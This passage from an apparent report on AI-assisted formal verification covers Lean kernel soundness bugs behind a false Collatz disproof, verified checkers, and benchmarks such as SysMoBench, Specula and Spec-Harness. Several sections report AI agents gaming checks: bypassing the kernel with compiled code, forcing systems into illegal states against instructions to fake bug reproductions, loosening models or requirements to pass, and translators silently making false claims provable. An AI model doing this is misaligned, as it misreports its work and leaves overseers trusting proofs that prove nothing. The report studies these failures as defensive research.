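The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the caller read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by stating an enormous size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, and any Lean program that requested a read of that size could trigger it. It belongs to the fifth link in the chain described in the first section, which runs from code to compiler, runtime and hardware.

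The crash comes from the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It requests as much memory as the archive states it needs, without checking the stated size against the length of the file. If that size is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the size first. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part of lean-zip, so the bug belongs to the first link, from intent to specification. Users want an archive library to survive a malicious archive, but no specification required this.

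Both bugs start with the same unchecked size. A specification requiring the archive reader to reject any size larger than the file would have prevented the crash and kept lean-zip from reaching the overflow. The overflow could still have affected other Lean programs.

The clean result for the rest of the code is good evidence of memory safety, but weaker evidence for the value of the theorems. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, while the round-trip theorem is about whether decompression returns the original bytes. Lean already prevents most memory errors, even in programs without proofs. The agent credited Lean's type system when it called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. An unproved compression library in Lean might have done equally well, but the experiment didn't test one.

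### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that repeatedly changes a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and otherwise multiplying it by three and adding one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with the help of AI. It was wrong, but it contained no placeholders and relied on no extra axioms. Both the Lean kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a kernel bug and reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is false by definition. In Lean's logic, any statement can be proved from `False`. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard,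 2026) uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1.

The kernel is supposed to prevent this by checking *types*. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of whole numbers". A statement is also a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that every part of the expression has the type required there. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that logicians introduced types so that nobody could write down paradoxes like Russell's set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If the kernel accepts an expression with the wrong type, Lean loses that protection.

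The missing check concerned definitions of new types. A user can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean's developers call this a nested inductive type, because "tree" occurs inside "list of trees". To check such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a parameter the definition never uses disappears during this step, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it, even if that expression had the wrong type.

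Ordinary Lean files could not exploit the gap, because the part of Lean that reads them checks the parameter before the kernel sees it. The exploit instead used a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and builds definitions and proofs, to pass the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, rejects suggestions to restrict metaprograms because an attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

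The false proof needed a different bug to get past nanoda, which did check the position that the official kernel skipped. When an expression extracted a field from a record, the old version of nanoda did not verify that the record had the type the expression named. The false proof put such an expression in the position that the official kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the report on the kernel, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

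Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the language model had seen the report on nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that language models able to find such bugs had only just become available.

De Moura's team published a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and the next day's test version of Lean included it. Brossard advises anyone who uses Lean for security-critical software to recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel, since acceptance by a faulty kernel doesn't establish that a proof is valid. Rechecking is unlikely to invalidate proofs written in good faith, because the bug required a malformed definition that Lean's normal checks would have caught and that somebody is very unlikely to construct by accident.

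### The bug hunt and the objection to second checkers

The Collatz bug was one of several found that summer. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before the disproof appeared. After the disproof, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further programming mistakes, all of which again required a metaprogram. De Moura lists six fixes for them, and on 24 August he published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt.

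These bugs belong to the fourth link, from proof to proof checker. Leroy thought this link was probably the least of CompCert users' worries, but he was writing when only people looked for such bugs. De Moura now expects more of these bugs, and Brossard quotes him saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

The usual defence is to check each proof with a second, independent kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that this is worthwhile. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also accepted the faulty proof. Independent checking also requires the proof assistant to store each proof in full, which takes a lot of memory.

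De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives the best reply, which is that nanoda caught every bug Selsam found. Strictly, Paulson's historical claim still stands, because Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs and nobody had published a result that relied on them. But it does show that nanoda would have stopped such a result. Even the Collatz disproof gives some support to the case for a second checker, since it had to combine two unrelated bugs and worked only against an outdated copy.

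A second checker is more useful the more independent it is of the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over the official method for handling these types. Differential testing has the same weakness, since it can miss a bug that the compared programs share.

Paulson's other argument, that Lean's kernel does too much, is harder to answer. Lean builds data types like the tree above into its logic, so the kernel needs complicated code to check them. Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few simple axioms and derive such types as ordinary theorems. A mistake in that derivation makes the proof fail, but it can't introduce a contradiction. This approach requires a great deal of tedious work from the proof assistant's developers, and Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Adding a second checker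 doesn't simplify Lean's kernel, but Lean's developers have since started to simplify the kernel's logic, which partly meets this objection.

### Have agents exploited kernel bugs by themselves?

In *Riemann con leche*, published on 3 December, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, though agents that rig tests might be expected to attack the kernel too when a proof is hard and a kernel bug offers a shortcut. He has only seen "publicity stunts" that made it look as if an agent had done so unasked.

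This is one person's experience, but few people are better placed to notice. It also fits the vericoding benchmarks, where the agents that cheated used much easier methods than exploiting kernel bugs, such as leaving placeholders or defining a function as whatever the specification requires. Once graders block the easy methods, agents will have more reason to exploit kernel bugs, so the remark may not hold for long. Lean's reference manual is cautious and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

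### Kernels with their own proofs

More thorough testing of a kernel still misses some bugs, as it does with any other program. The alternative is to prove the kernel correct. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35 came out in October 2026 with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. A user can run all of them on a project with one command, `lake check --paranoid`.

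Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent. Breitner's earlier checker, a modified nanoda, justified every step in a simple system of set theory, so each proof it accepted came with its own guarantee. It handled a large part of Lean's mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

The proof for con-leche covers the checker as a whole, so each new proof needs no extra work. "Consistent" here means that for every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, there is a *model* in set theory, an interpretation under which all the accepted statements are true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The proof doesn't slow con-leche down either. Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical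 library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads.

Several assumptions remain:

- Set theory is itself consistent. Most mathematicians take this for granted, and Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that relates a similar type theory to standard set theory with additional axioms about very large sets.
- The proof about con-leche is valid. The official kernel checked it, and that is the program whose bugs made con-leche necessary.
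- Lean's compiler and runtime correctly turn con-leche into a running program.

The second assumption carries little risk, although it sounds circular. Every known kernel bug required a carefully malformed definition, so an honest proof about con-leche would be very unlikely to depend on such a bug. Other checkers can also check the proof, which is one of the standard tests in the Kernel Arena, a public site that compares 36 checkers for Lean. The official kernel takes 3.6 minutes to check it, according to Lean's *Checker "official"*.

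The third assumption matters more, because the overflow that lean-zip exposed was in the same Lean runtime. Breitner addressed it with con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that he made using AI. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's method. A bug in Lean's runtime might make con-leche accept a bad proof, but Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug, so con-ron should still reject it.

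When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche, one of these checkers. Project size may become a bigger problem than soundness. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines of Lean.

### When a proof runs compiled code

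A verified kernel gives no protection if a proof bypasses it by running compiled code, because the kernel then takes the result of the calculation as an axiom. Some of the agents' proofs in the Vero benchmark bypassed the kernel this way.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how this can go wrong. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string. By definition, the function returns the empty string when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could use the definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled code to show that it was not, then derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction in a few lines. The editor displayed the check marks that normally indicate a complete proof.

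The kernel had no bug in this case. It had accepted a false axiom, and anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen an extra entry for the compiled calculation. Vero's graders reject results with such an entry, and the string bug is a good reason for that rule.

### Buzzard's four questions

A reader who hears that Lean has checked an AI-written proof therefore needs to find out several things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, framed them as four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's reference manual and the new kernels provide tools for answering most of them.

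1. *Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?* Find the main theorem and read it, along with every definition it uses. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, so that 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. No tool can answer this question, and a later section covers how people try to measure the match.
2. *Does the code compile?* Build the project in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because building it runs code that could delete files. Use the version of Lean that the authors used. For Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB.
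3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* Ask Lean to print the theorem's axioms. Only three should appear: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. Then write the statement in a separate file and run the tool comparator, which confirms that the submitted proof is of that statement. Without this step, a project could redefine the notation so that the theorem on the screen means something else.
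4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* Run `lake check --paranoid` with current versions of all the kernels. If one of them rejects the proof, don't rely on it until somebody has explained why.

The order is sensible, since answering the last three questions well does not help if the theorem is the wrong one. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

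Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files on a website whose content is written by language models. All six kernel checks accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean, and eight theorems listed a standard axiom that the site had said they did not use. Both problems came from changes in Lean, not faulty proofs. The more serious problem, found by asking the first question, was that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Agents did the reading for this audit and may have missed others. In this small sample, a reader would have gained much more from comparing the site's statements with the files than from running a sixth kernel.

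The four questions are about theorems. For software, a reader also has to ask whether the theorems cover each function they call, and what those functions run on. lean-zip could pass all four and still overflow a buffer, because no kernel checks the runtime or the parts of a library that have no theorems.

For lean-zip, the Lean kernel checked the proofs about compression, fuzzers tested the compiled library for memory errors and crashes, and kirancodes compared the bugs the fuzzers found with what the proofs covered. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader or the runtime. The official kernel and an outdated nanoda both accepted the Collatz disproof, and a person had to trace the fault. con-leche and con-ron now have machine-checked proofs of their own, but nobody has proved the official kernel correct, or the compilers that all these checkers depend on.

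## Formal models that do not match the code: SysMoBench

The proof about con-leche applies directly to con-leche's source code, because the checker is a Lean program. Few developers write software in the language of a proof assistant, so somebody usually has to describe the program in such a language before proving anything about it. If this description, called a formal model, differs from the code, a theorem proved about the model may be false of the program. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this problem by proving theorems about the compiled code itself, but their proofs cover only a single thread. For systems with several threads or servers, developers more often check a small, separate formal model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write such models so that they match the code.

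### What a model checker does

In a concurrent program, several threads share memory, and in a distributed system, several servers exchange messages. Many bugs in both appear only when events happen in a particular order. A test run follows just one order, but two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion.

TLA+ is a language for describing such systems. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies use it to check critical infrastructure. A formal model in TLA+ consists of variables, their initial values, and *actions*, each of which changes the variables in one indivisible step. An *invariant* is a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. The *model checker* TLC starts from the initial state, applies every possible action, repeats this from each new state, and checks that every state satisfies the invariants.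 If an invariant fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure, called a *counterexample*.

One of the formal models in the SysMoBench paper describes a spinlock, a lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take until it succeeds. Each thread is idle, trying, spinning or holding the lock, and a variable records whether the lock is taken. In the central action, a thread checks the lock and takes it if it is free. The invariant is that at most one thread holds the lock. With two threads, the formal model has 14 reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them.

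Suppose somebody splits that action in two, so that looking and taking become separate steps. TLC would then find this counterexample:

1. Thread A sees that the lock is free.
2. Thread B sees that the lock is free.
3. Thread A takes the lock.
4. Thread B takes the lock.

Whether this is a bug depends on the code. The real spinlock, from the operating system Asterinas, checks and takes the lock in one indivisible operation, so the counterexample would be a false alarm. If the real code used two steps, checking the original formal model would miss a serious bug. TLC can't distinguish these cases because it checks only the formal model.

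TLC also checks only the system size somebody has chosen, such as three threads. Unlike a proof for any number of threads, its result doesn't automatically extend to four.

### Eleven systems and four levels of checking

SysMoBench uses four components of Asterinas and seven distributed systems, with between 175 and 5,360 lines of code each. In the basic set-up, the language model receives the code, a list of actions it must include and a list of details it should leave out. The benchmark then checks the formal model at four levels:

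- **Syntax.** A parser checks whether the file is valid TLA+.
- **Runtime.** TLC runs the formal model, and the score is the share of actions that run without errors.
- **Conformance.** The score is the share of actions in the real code whose recorded behaviour the formal model allows.
- **Invariants.** The researchers supply rules that the system should obey, a language model adapts them to the names in the formal model, and TLC checks how many hold.

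The researchers published newer scores in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. Much of the same team built Specula, a system of agents that writes and repairs formal models. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same four measures to five other systems.

| Who wrote the formal model | Systems | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
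|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), basic set-up | etcd | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), translating statement by statement | etcd | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |
| Eleven language models (2026) | All eleven | Mostly near 100% | 30–92% | About 46% on average | About 41% on average |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | Five others | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | Five others | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

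Scores varied widely around the 2026 averages. On invariants, the weakest language model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%. Most models did well on the simple locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on each of two distributed systems, Redis Raft and Xline CURP.

The most worrying result is in the second row of the table, where a formal model of etcd obeyed 92% of the rules but matched only 15% of the code's actions. To someone who checked only the rules, the model would have looked nearly perfect.

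The formal models failed mostly on *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually, such as every thread releasing its lock. In the 2025 tests, they violated 41.9% of these, compared with 8.3% of the *safety* properties, which forbid something bad, such as two threads holding the same lock at once. A common cause of the liveness violations was a missing assumption that a thread able to continue will eventually do so.

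A low conformance score doesn't always mean a bad formal model. A blog review of the benchmark, *SysMoBench* (2026), objects that the measure may penalise good abstraction, since a useful formal model often merges steps that the code performs separately. Cheng, Tang and colleagues specify the level of detail in each task, which partly answers the objection, but they acknowledge that a formal model coarser than the recorded steps can fail. The review also notes that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election, so the scores may not apply to other kinds of software.

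### The textbook instead of the code

etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on a common log of commands. When the researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd's Raft code, the result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC. They then noticed that it was essentially the formal model from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little about etcd in it. Checking it would give an etcd developer more confidence in the published protocol and almost none in etcd.

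Real systems sometimes depart from the textbook on purpose. MongoDB's replication follows Raft, but Cheng, Su and colleagues found in its revision history that users can configure it to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. Textbook Raft requires a majority to have the entry in durable storage first. In a formal model copied from the textbook, committed entries would therefore survive a power cut on every server, but a MongoDB user with the faster setting could lose them.

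Claude Sonnet's formal model of leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed systems, contained a more specific mistake. Each ZooKeeper server keeps a table of votes with one entry per sender, so a server's new vote overwrites its old one. The formal model instead put all votes into a set and never removed any. Suppose five servers hold an election in which the winner needs three votes:

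1. Servers 1 and 3 vote for server 1.
2. Server 3 changes its vote to server 5.
3. Server 2 votes for server 1.

The real code now has two votes for server 1. The formal model still contains server 3's old vote, so a rule that counts votes finds three and can elect server 1. If servers 4 and 5 then vote for server 5, the formal model can have two leaders, and TLC would report a serious bug that ZooKeeper doesn't have.

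The same formal model also left out how servers handle messages from later election rounds, which arrive in every election. ZooKeeper's servers number their election rounds. When a server receives a message from a later round, the code raises the server's own round number to match and then processes the message. The formal model accepted only messages from the current round or earlier ones, so TLC never explored what happens after a later one arrives and would have missed any bug there.

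### Comparing the formal model with recorded runs

Conformance testing can catch both of these mistakes. The researchers add logging to the real system, run it, and record each action with the state before and after it. TLC then checks each recorded step separately to see whether the formal model allows it. In step 2 of the election, server 3's recorded vote would change from server 1 to server 5. The formal model can only reach a state that contains both votes, so it would fail on this step, and the failure would show that the action that handles incoming votes is faulty.

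This method tests only recorded behavior. In one run on a read-write lock from Asterinas, the recording contained no call to a function for upgradeable reads, so the benchmark could not evaluate that action. The recordings also simplify the state by reducing a server's log to its length and the election term of its last entry, which isn't enough to check an action that reads an entry in the middle.

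Even a complete recording would not expose a formal model that allows behavior the code does not have. If the ZooKeeper formal model had permitted both the correct result and the wrong one, every recorded step would have passed. An agent that has to repair a formal model until it fits the recordings can succeed by loosening it, because a formal model that allows any behavior passes every such test.

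Cheng, Su and colleagues give an example from the database Kudu. An agent made the formal model fit a recording by changing it so that a server always overwrites the end of its log when new entries arrive. The change also let a delayed message erase an entry that the servers had already committed. Specula caught the mistake by having TLC check the changed model against the rule that servers never disagree about committed entries. In the correct repair, a server overwrites only entries that conflict with the new ones.

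Using both checks makes it harder to cheat, but a formal model can still get a full score and behave differently from the code. The score shows only that the formal model allows the recorded steps and obeys the chosen rules in the states TLC explored.

### Why a doubtful formal model still finds real bugs

Boris Cherny formalized the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, with a couple of short prompts. Claude wrote most of the formal description in Lean and some of it in TLA+. The work led to 16 fixes, including some for race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which operations finish. According to Tolmach and Klaus, some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others replied that nobody knew what the proofs verified.

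The success and the doubts are compatible, because showing that a program has a bug takes different evidence from showing that it has none. A counterexample lists steps that anyone can try on the real program. If the program fails, it has a bug, however poor the formal model that produced them. When the checker finds nothing, there are no steps to try, so the conclusion that the program is correct depends on the formal model including every behaviour that could go wrong. Claude may have left one out, for example by wrongly assuming that a callback never re-enters the code that called it.

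Specula's agents tried to reproduce rule violations in the real code. Of these violations, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the formal model or the rules, even though the models had already passed the comparison with recorded runs. Without the attempt to reproduce them, roughly half the reports would have been false alarms.

One of the real bugs, present since 2021, was in libgomp, the library that the GCC compiler uses for parallel programs. The library has two ways to wake a waiting thread, and one of them omitted a call that marks work as pending. The woken thread could go back to sleep with work still in the queue, and the program would hang. This happens only if another thread finishes its task at the wrong moment. Specula added a pause to that thread, which made the program hang every time.

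Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, at a median cost of $57 and less than four hours per system. The agents found 49 of these bugs by reading and describing the code, before TLC reported anything. This supports Tolmach and Klaus's view that formalization helps find bugs partly because the writer has to make assumptions explicit.

Much less detailed formal models have also been useful. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only recorded runs of a small etcd program. The resulting counterexample matched an open etcd bug reported after the language model's training data ended. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three codebases, and real bugs in a drone autopilot.

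Agents can also game the reproduction step. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. The agents correctly gave up on 33, but "reproduced" the other six by forcing the running system into an illegal state, which their instructions prohibited. Claude Opus 4.8 did not do this. An agent may also try to loosen the requirement that a bug violates instead of fixing the bug. The newsletter Computer Things describes an agent that often suggested declaring race conditions acceptable after TLC had found one. A clean result after such a change would not show that the race condition was gone.

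### Translating the code by fixed rules

To show that a program has no bugs of a certain kind, one needs a good reason to believe that the formal model leaves nothing out. This is why Tolmach and Klaus prefer mechanical translation. The translator's developers can prove each of its rules correct and extend the result to whole programs by induction on their structure, much as Leroy did for CompCert. Fixing a faulty rule also corrects every translation that uses it, while formal models written by a language model have to be fixed one at a time.

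The approach requires a formal definition of the source language, and proving the translator correct is a large project. Existing tools also cover only part of a language. Aeneas, which Breitner used for con-ron, translates Rust into Lean, and Microsoft uses it to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. But Aeneas is designed for safe Rust, and according to slides from Lean (2026), about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software come from *unsafe* Rust, which allows operations that the compiler cannot check. A team at Google is building a tool for unsafe Rust that lets developers state the preconditions and postconditions of an opaque operation as axioms, each of which adds to the trusted base.

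A mechanical translation also keeps details that make model checking harder, because each extra variable can multiply the number of states. Specula's agents deliberately simplified their formal models, but its check of one module of CometBFT, a consensus system for blockchains, still visited 393 million distinct states. An abstract formal model may therefore be the only practical choice for a distributed protocol. Whoever writes it then has to argue separately that it represents everything relevant the code does, and Tolmach and Klaus warn that automatic formalization tends to omit this argument. Amazon's developers link Cedar's formal model to the product by testing the two against each other, as a later section explains. Even a perfect link would not show whether the rules themselves are too weak.

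In SysMoBench, people wrote the task descriptions, the rules and the logging code, and software checked the syntax, the recorded steps and the invariants. Nobody checked behaviour that no run had recorded. Specula's agents reproduced bugs in the real code, and developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the researchers reported, but nobody has shown that the 48 systems have no other bugs. Claude wrote both the formal models of the Agent SDK and the 16 fixes, and nobody has established that the models match the code.

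## Measuring whether a specification says what was meant

A proof of the wrong rules is of little use, even if the formal model matches the code exactly. Language models now write many of these rules too. A verifier cannot check whether they are the right ones, so in 2026 several research groups looked for automatic ways to measure how well a generated specification matches the original request.

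### Testing a specification before any program exists

A specification can be both weak and overstrict, accepting wrong behaviour on one input and rejecting right behaviour on another. Lahiri describes a measure of both errors that needs only tests, each consisting of an input and a known right output:

- The specification should accept every known right output. Any rejection shows that it is overstrict.
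- Somebody then alters each output, for example by deleting an element, and the specification should reject the result. If it rejects only a small share of the altered outputs, it is probably weak.

Many papers call these two properties soundness and completeness but disagree about which is which, so scores under those names are easy to misread.

Lahiri's example is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays. With different names, it reads:

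```
ensures forall v :: v in common ==> (Has(a, v) && Has(b, v))
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |common| ==> common[i] != common[j]
```

The symbol `==>` means "implies". The first line requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and the second forbids repeats. Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong". The repair changes one symbol, replacing the `==>` in the first line with `<==>`, "if and only if". For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the two versions give these results:

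| Output | Original, with `==>` | Repaired, with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], the right answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |

The original specification accepts the empty list for any two arrays, just as the sorting postcondition that checks only order accepts it for any input. The repaired version also requires the result to contain every element the arrays share. It still accepts [3, 2], an output that is wrong only if the user cares about the order. Lahiri therefore measures the share of altered outputs a specification rejects, rather than requiring it to reject them all.

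Across the whole evaluation, the automatic measure found three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications, all of which the human reviewers had missed. Expert reading is therefore not a fully reliable standard either.

### What verifiers accept

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of measure to 14,936 specifications for Java methods that a verifier had already accepted. Six language models (mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o) and two traditional tools had generated the specifications.

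Spec-Harness replaces the body of a method with one fixed input and output. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts this pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the pair doesn't count, so a specification won't look wrong just because the prover is weak.

Of the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 5.6% of cases, the language model had changed the program, and a few cases had both problems. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

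One of the faulty specifications is for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character alone. Its postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become *some* capital, so a program that turns "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. Its precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly, and a program may do anything with an excluded input. Both faults therefore make the specification weak. To repair it, the postcondition has to demand more and the precondition less.

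The verifier accepted specifications from Houdini, a traditional tool, for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, the highest rate of any approach, but only 2% of the methods got an adequate specification. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

The scores also work as feedback. Misu and colleagues let coding agents see the scores while writing specifications, then graded the specifications on tests the agents had not seen. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol improved clearly on both benchmarks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved less, and on one benchmark the share of its specifications that the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45%. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls.

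When two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications, their verdict on overall adequacy matched that of Spec-Harness in only 67 cases. Spec-Harness also gets its expected outputs by running the existing Java method, so if the method has a bug, a specification that requires the buggy result gets full marks. It therefore measures how well a specification describes the code, and the code reflects the user's intent only if it is correct.

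### From compiling to faithful

Rates of compiling or passing the verifier are much higher than rates of faithfulness in every study that measured both:

| Language model | Specifications | Accepted by the tool | Also passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 164 in Rocq | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | The same 164 | 67% | 15% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 120 for Java, SpecGenBench | 88% | 60% |
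| The same, with feedback | The same 120 | 88% | 75% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 120 for Java, FormalBench | 74% | 25% |
| The same, with feedback | The same 120 | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), four set-ups | 189 in Lean | 85–96% | No reliable figure |

The Rocq figures come from *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave each language model a description and a reference program for every problem in HumanEval, then tested the resulting specifications on an average of 756 correct outputs and ten wrong ones per problem. A correct output counted as accepted only if Gemini proved in Rocq that the output satisfies the specification.

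This makes the 28% look worse than it is. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, only 30% passed, mostly because Gemini could not find all the proofs. The differences between the language models are more informative, because Yang and colleagues used the same prover for all of them.

The Lean figures have a similar problem. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 tasks, 189 of which they could also test on examples. Out of 756 attempts at those tasks, 185 passed and 469 failed, but at least 357 of the failures came from errors in the test harness. They also wrote a specification by hand that would get a perfect score on a benchmark that tests only postconditions. Its postcondition accepts every correct output and rejects every incorrect one, but its precondition excludes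 every input the program must handle.

Comparing a specification with a trusted reference avoids the dependence on sampled outputs. *VerusEval* (2026) does this for Rust contracts in Verus. If the generated contract implies the reference, it is at least as strong, and if the reference implies the generated contract, it is not overstrict. Verus proves each direction for all inputs. The comparison can mislead if the reference is faulty. Nair and colleagues show one such reference from the Lean benchmark CLEVER, which should define the area of a triangle. Because of a misplaced condition, it constrains the result only when the side has length zero. It therefore accepts an area of 999 for a side of 2 and a height of 3, and a correct specification would look overstrict in comparison.

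### A false claim that became provable

A language model can also make a translation look good by quietly correcting errors in the original. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *FaithformBench*, using steps from mathematical arguments. They took steps that people had marked as valid, made false versions of them, and had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step must also be false, so if a prover can prove the translation, the system has changed the meaning.

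One step started from 3ˣ = 5 and correctly arrived at the value 45, while the altered version gave 51. A system called Kimina declared *x* to be a real number in the correct step but a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement began with an impossible assumption, and Lean could prove it. In a program's specification, the same change of type would create a precondition that no input could satisfy.

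All four systems trained specifically for such translation often corrected errors silently, and the ones that translated valid steps best did so most. The four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect a tension between translating valid steps well and preserving errors, which seems plausible if a system's training rewarded it for producing provable statements.

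The benchmark gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translation. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would pass, although its output would have nothing to do with the input. The tests also cover only mathematics, not programs.

### Checking for consistency

Most real requests come with neither a reference specification nor a large set of correct outputs. Several tools therefore check whether different descriptions of the same program agree.

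Clover (Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares a program's code, its formal annotations and its plain-language description, so agreement shows only that the three are consistent with one another. In one of its checks, a language model writes a new description from the annotations alone, and GPT-4 judges whether it matches the original. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *claimcheck* that this check accepted all 60 correct programs and rejected between 40% and 70% of the faulty ones, depending on the kind of fault.

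claimcheck applies the same back-translation to specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. One language model describes the specification in English without seeing the request, and another compares the description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, and the specification required

```
a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first model reported that the result *c* contains everything except the last element, which made the mismatch with "front" easy to see. Hiding the request from this model matters because a reader who expects "remove the front element" may read that meaning into the formula. When Amster and colleagues showed the model the request, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications.

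Amster and colleagues tested it on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications. In earlier test sets, none of the correct examples had been edited, so a judge could score well just by detecting edits. They therefore included 1,029 specifications that they had rewritten without changing the meaning.

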